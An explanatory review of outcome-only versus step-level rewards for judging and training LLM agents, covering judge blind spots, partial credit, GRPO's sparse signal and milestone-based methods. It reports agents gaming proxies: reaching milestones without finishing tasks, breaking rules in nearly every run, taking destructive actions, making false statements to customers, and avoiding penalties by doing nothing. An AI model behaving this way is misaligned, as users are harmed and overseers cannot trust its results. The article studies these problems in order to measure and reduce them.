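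Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed 94% to 95% of the flags, depending on the agent. This check covers false alarms but not missed violations, and GPT-5 judged its own runs as well as those of other models. The measure also treats every violation as equally serious. Only 24% to 35% of the violations in the airline runs were actions that broke a rule. Most of the others were false statements to the customer, which can be harmful but aren't the same as an unauthorized refund.

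### What a judge misses when it sees only the reply

*trajectory-judge* measures the problem by inserting faults deliberately instead of relying on human labels. A script handles refund requests correctly at a simulated support desk. A program then changes one step of a run and replays it, so every faulty run is paired with the correct original. Some of these faults don't change the result. If the agent refunds an eligible customer without checking eligibility first, the customer still gets the right amount and the same message.

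The main measure compares how often a judge flags faulty runs with how often it flags their twins:

$$\Delta=P(\text{flag}\mid\text{faulty run})-P(\text{flag}\mid\text{clean twin}).$$

A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For the four types of fault that leave the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. The model received identical text for the clean twins and flagged them just as often, so $\Delta$ was zero and the flag rates don't show that it detected any of these faults. When *trajectory-judge* repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the same prompt flagged only 20% to 26% of the faulty runs.

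When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of 100 clean ones. The instructions accounted for part of the improvement. When the model was given every step but told to judge only the reply, $\Delta$ was 0.69.

Showing the judge the agent's steps didn't make it check the agent's reply. In another 50 runs, the agent followed the procedure but added an invented statement to its reply, such as a claim that it had cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. The step-checking judge caught only nine of these, and eight of the nine contained the same sentence about a voucher.

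Planted faults aren't typical of the mistakes agents make on their own. When the Qwen model itself handled 60 requests, a rule checker found 13 faulty runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of these 13 runs and 18 of the other 47, while the step-checking judge flagged 6 of the 13 and 4 of the 47. The reply often shows that a job is unfinished, so the reply-only judge distinguished faulty runs from the rest about as well as the step-checking judge did.

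A program or milestone rubric that checks only the final state would catch a refund of the wrong amount but not a skipped eligibility check. An estimate of the chance of success would also miss the skipped check, because skipping it doesn't make the refund less likely to go through. Catching such violations requires scoring whether each step is correct, or using milestones that record whether each required event took place.

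### Partial credit without finished work

Partial credit can make a system that rarely completes its task look useful. WebShop, a simulated online shop, gives partial credit for buying a product that meets only some of the user's requirements. In tests by Wang, Yan and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model using ReAct, a common agent prompt, averaged 40.1 points out of 100 but met the full request only 11.3% of the time. Someone who asked for a waterproof jacket and received an ordinary one would probably return it, so the average score overstates how useful the agent was.

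Partial credit can also change which system looks better. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, the same model earned a partial score of 9.0 with ReAct and completed 1.2% of the tasks. With Reflexion, which has the model write notes on its failures and try again, it scored 7.1 but completed 3.9%. Both completion rates are very low, but a similar reversal occurred among strong agents on OSWorld-Pro. A developer comparing agents therefore needs the completion rate and the rate of rule violations as well as the partial score.

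### Why rare success slows training

In training, the choice of score also determines what an agent can learn from its failures. A popular method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the agent attempt the same task $n$ times and compares the reward $r_i$ of each run with the group's average:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes the actions in run $i$ more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all $n$ runs fail, every reward equals the average, and the agent learns nothing from the whole group. The same is true if all of them succeed.

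If each run succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n.$$

At a success rate of 2%, about 85% of groups of eight runs contain no success ($0.98^8 \approx 0.85$), and the agent learns nothing from them.

| Success rate | Mixed results in a group of 8 | Mixed results in a group of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% |
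| 2% | 15% | 48% |
| 5% | 34% | 81% |
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 98% | 15% | 48% |

Real training runs waste many attempts this way. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *My FAULT* that 59% to 64% of the groups in their preliminary ALFWorld training had identical outcomes.

A single success in a group also gives a noisy training signal. In a group of eight with one success, the formula gives $A_i=2.65$ to the successful run and −0.38 to each of the others. Training then reinforces every action in the successful run, including its mistakes, and discourages every action in the other seven, including the good ones. Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers, that this gets worse as runs get longer, because one wrong tool call at turn 3 can cause dozens of later correct actions to receive the same penalty.

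Wang, Yan and colleagues looked at actions that their agent took from identical states in different runs. At the worst point in training, more than 40% of these actions received credit in one run and blame in another. Over enough runs, the conflicting signals average out to each action's real effect. Outcome-only training can therefore still find good behaviour, but it may need far more runs.

### Step labels in mathematics

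Researchers first compared the two kinds of supervision on mathematics problems. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that feedback on final answers led to about as few wrong answers as feedback on steps. But correct reasoning required feedback on the steps, according to the summary in *trajectory-judge*.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people check every step of a model's solutions, then trained a verifier to predict those verdicts. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), training the verifier on step verdicts improved performance by about 8% compared with training it on final answers. The verifier was used to assess candidate solutions, so the result doesn't show that step rewards are better for training an agent by reinforcement learning.

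Human step labels are expensive, and Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether they are necessary in principle. Suppose each step earns a hidden reward, and a run's outcome $R$ is the sum of these rewards. Someone has recorded $N$ runs of $H$ steps each and knows only the totals. A simple approach is to find the step rewards whose sums best match those totals:

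$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r}\sum_{\text{runs}}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H}r(s_h,a_h)-R\right)^2,$$

where $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and the action at step $h$. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average real reward of a new policy $\pi$, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the average that the fitted rewards predict for it. Jia and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}},$$

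where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often the new policy takes an action in a state and how often the recorded policy did.

Surprisingly, $C$ compares single steps instead of whole runs. Suppose a task has 20 yes-or-no choices, the recorded policy chose at random, and the new policy always chooses correctly. The new policy is twice as likely to make each correct choice, so $C$ is 2. But it is $2^{20}$ (about a million) times as likely to produce the whole correct run, so a bound that used this ratio would be useless.

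The single-step ratio is enough because runs share states. Fitted rewards could match one run's total by being too high early and too low later. But when many runs pass through the same state, what follows doesn't depend on how they got there, so early and late errors can't cancel in every combination of beginning and ending.

This proof needs several assumptions:

- The recorded runs are independent and come from one fixed policy.
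- The true reward function is among the candidates.
- The recorded policy took every relevant action often enough for $C$ to be small.
- The current state contains everything that matters for what happens next.

The last two are hard to satisfy for language agents. If no recorded run reached the final repair in a software task, $C$ is infinite. If the "state" is the agent's full text history, two runs that differ in their first step never share a state again, and $C$ in the example would be about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem for models that treat the whole preceding text as the state.

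The result also concerns the amount of data, and it holds up to factors that grow with the length of the task. The error grows with $H^{3/2}$, so the bound allows a task ten times as long to need a thousand times as many runs.

"Process supervision" is also defined narrowly here, as knowing the true reward of each step. If the only true reward is 1 for finishing the task, every earlier step has a true reward of 0, and the step rewards add no information beyond the outcome. A person's judgment that a step was wrong, or a program's report that a milestone has been met, is a different kind of information, and the theorem doesn't show that it is unnecessary.

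Jia and colleagues also compared two scores that developers derive from outcomes. Suppose an agent can take one of two three-step routes, both starting from a 0.5 chance of success:

| Route | Chance of success after each step | Sum of chances | Sum of step gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.3 |

An agent rewarded at every step with the chance of success would prefer Route B, which fails a fifth of the time, while one rewarded with step gains would prefer Route A. The paper proves that accurately measured step gains from any policy lead to the same best behaviour as the real reward, while the chance of success may not. This supports Setlur and colleagues' use of a separate prover, although the error in the estimated gains has to be small in every situation the new agent reaches.

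### Step rewards in agent training

Several projects in 2026 compared the two kinds of reward on agents. BEACON, a method by Wang, Yan and colleagues, uses a program to detect milestones such as picking up an object. Each action leading up to a milestone earns a bonus, and actions closer to the milestone earn larger ones. BEACON then compares the bonuses only among runs that reached the same milestone, and adds the result to GRPO's usual comparison of outcomes.

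In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use an LLM judge instead. It reads each action and what happened next, such as an error message, and votes on whether the action was good. They add the average of its votes to the outcome reward. They build on an earlier system, RLAnything, which they say consistently outperformed outcome-only training for agents that operate computer interfaces, play text games or write code.

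In FAULT, a method by Zhu and colleagues, the agent diagnoses the mistakes in its own finished runs and quotes the step where each occurred. FAULT uses recent outcomes to estimate how strongly each kind of mistake is linked to failure, and penalizes those steps accordingly.

*Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for scoring only the outcome. Pu and colleagues used their method, CANOPY, to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate everyday apps and hidden tests check the result. A run scored 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. With a generous step limit at test time, the model's success rate on the standard test tasks rose from 32.4% to 83.2%. The same principles raised a smaller model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 31.3% to 47.9%. Pu and colleagues also tried rewarding the share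 of tests passed.

| Project and task | Source of the extra reward | Outcome only | With the extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEACON, long household tasks | Milestones checked by a program | 53.5% | 92.9% |
| BEACON, online shop | Milestones checked by a program | 56.8% | 75.6% |
| OpenClaw-RL, maths with tools | LLM judge | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| OpenClaw-RL, computer desktop | LLM judge | 0.31 | 0.33 |
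| FAULT, household tasks | The agent's own diagnosis | 80.6% | 91.0% |
| FAULT, search questions | The agent's own diagnosis | 46.5% | 43.8% |
| CANOPY, everyday apps | Share of hidden tests passed | 79.5% | 77.7% |

The rows use different agents and training budgets, so only comparisons within a row mean much, and even there the smallest differences are weak evidence. OpenClaw-RL tested its desktop agent on the same tasks used to train it, and CANOPY compared rewards using one training run for each kind. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) reports large speed-ups from step rewards in single pilot runs, but only a modest effect when the training was repeated with different random seeds.

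Some of BEACON's gain also has little to do with measuring progress. GiGPO, which needs no milestones, compares actions that different runs took from the same state. It reached 79.5% on the long household tasks, about two-thirds of the way from GRPO's result to BEACON's.

### Where success is common enough

Before training, CANOPY's agent already solved 22.8% of the standard test tasks under the step limit used in training. At that rate, a group of eight runs would include both successes and failures 87% of the time, although the figure would be much lower for the hardest tasks. Pu and colleagues used groups of 32, and after about ten training steps there were no more groups in which every run failed.

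With groups of eight, the final success rate was 16.4 points lower. Using smaller groups also cut the total number of runs to a quarter, so the drop isn't entirely due to missing successes. Pu and colleagues changed one setting at a time, so they didn't test whether partial credit would have helped the smaller groups, where it could help most.

Training with such large groups took 259,200 runs, with 32 runs on each of 90 tasks at each of 90 steps. That many runs is practical when the apps are simulated and a program can reset them. But Li and Shi are interested in agents that make real phone calls to banks, where each attempt takes a person's time and nobody can replay it.

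BEACON started from a much lower success rate. Before training, its 1.5-billion-parameter model completed none of the long household tasks with a plain prompt and 2% with ReAct. Milestones also helped most on these long tasks, adding 39 points, compared with 20 on short ones. FAULT shows a similar pattern across benchmarks, with a clear gain on household tasks of up to 30 steps and a small loss on search questions, which take far fewer steps.

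### Where failed runs differ in a checkable way

Rare success doesn't guarantee that a step reward will help. Li and Shi explain why with a short calculation. If the reward is the outcome $O$ plus $\beta$ times a progress score $\Phi$, its variance within a group is

$$\mathrm{Var}(O)+\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)+2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(O,\Phi).$$

When every run in a group fails, $O$ is the same for all of them, and only the middle term remains. The agent can then learn from the group only if the runs have different progress scores.

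One of the two kinds of work tested was formal theorem proving, where a program verifies each step and counts the goals still to prove. Failed attempts often remove different numbers of goals. A 4-billion-parameter model rewarded for each goal it removed reached a 90% success rate after an average of 4.4 rounds of training, compared with 7.0 when it was rewarded only for the outcome. The progress reward didn't raise the final success rate. Both versions eventually solved almost everything, except in one of the five outcome-only runs, which broke down during training.

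In software repair, the natural progress score was the share of hidden tests passed. Every failed run passed none of them, so this score added nothing to scoring only the outcome. A developer can easily check for this problem before training by scoring a few dozen runs and seeing whether the failed runs get different scores.

The differences also have to reflect real progress. When Wang, Yan and colleagues placed BEACON's milestones at random points in each run, average success on household tasks was 74.2%, barely above the 72.8% when only the outcome was scored. Success rose to 82.8% with half of the real milestones and 91.4% with all of them.

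Many agent tasks have no such milestones. Of the 42 methods Zhang examined in detail, 32 were designed to handle intermediate steps that nobody can check directly. These methods rely on judges, trained scorers or other substitutes, which brings back their errors and biases.

Mistakes are often easier to check than progress. A program can't easily check whether a phone call is bringing a billing dispute closer to resolution, but it can check whether the agent called outside business hours. Li and Shi therefore recommend penalizing specific forbidden actions while rewarding the outcome. On a set of command-line tasks, the penalty cut destructive actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per run. Task success was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference well within random variation.

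Such penalties address successes that break a rule, which an outcome score still rewards. In Li and Shi's simpler test tasks, agents trained on outcomes alone solved the task but broke a rule in nearly every run. But penalties can't replace the outcome reward. With penalties alone, task success fell to zero in every repetition, because agents can most reliably avoid forbidden actions by doing nothing.

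### How much weight the progress score carries

A flawed progress score does more harm the more the agent's reward depends on it. BEACON normally combines milestone rewards with an outcome comparison. Without that comparison, success on household tasks fell from 91.4% to 23.4%, far below outcome-only training, because the agent had learned to reach milestones in ways that didn't lead to finishing the task. In the online shop, the same change lowered success only from 75.6% to 67.9%, still 11 points above outcome-only training, because the milestones there lead more directly to the right purchase.

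Even a mild mismatch between the training score and the intended outcome can affect results. On WebShop, FAULT trained agents using the score that gives credit for partial matches. Its 4-billion-parameter agent beat SEED, the strongest rival, by 2.3 points on that score but was 2.7 points behind on purchases that met the full request. Zhu and colleagues think the training reward is a likely reason.

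Li and Shi found a related problem with rewards for good habits, such as reading a file before changing it. These habits help an agent that is still learning the task, but once an agent had mastered it, the agent tended to pursue the habits instead of improving further. A reward for removing goals from a proof didn't have this effect, because the agent must remove every goal to finish the proof.

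Developers can limit the harm by capping the progress reward. FAULT keeps the total penalty for a run smaller than the difference between success and failure, so in a group that contains both, every successful run scores higher than every failed one. When every run in a group has failed, the ranking still depends entirely on the progress score, and these are the groups that developers add progress scores for.
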